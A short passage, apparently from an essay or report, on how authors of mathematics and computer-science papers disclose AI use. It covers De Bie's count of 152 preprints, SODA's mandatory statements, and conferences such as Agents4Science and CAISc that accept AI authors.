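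Disclosure of AI use is still patchy where it is voluntary. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), Hendrik De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, checked 152 new mathematics preprints from one week in September 2026. He found that 85 (55.9%) did not mention AI, while 53 (34.9%) reported that it had helped with the mathematics. Some authors refused to name the model they had used. De Bie recommends that authors state which model helped with which theorem and how, or state explicitly that they used no AI. Springer, a large academic publisher, told his journal's editors that it would require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of the year.

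A mandatory statement can also be useless if the rule is vague. SODA required one, but Kretschmer found that few authors gave enough detail to help, and that those who broke the rule were rarely disciplined.

Agents4Science required AI first authors, and its *Open Conference of AI Agents for Science 2025* (2025) argued that refusing to credit AI as an author encourages researchers to hide what it did. CAISc (2026), a later conference, also accepts AI systems as authors and reviewers. But a venue can hold people responsible for a paper and still ask for a full account of what the AI did. Authors will be more willing to give one if reviewers don't mark a paper down simply because AI did much of the work.
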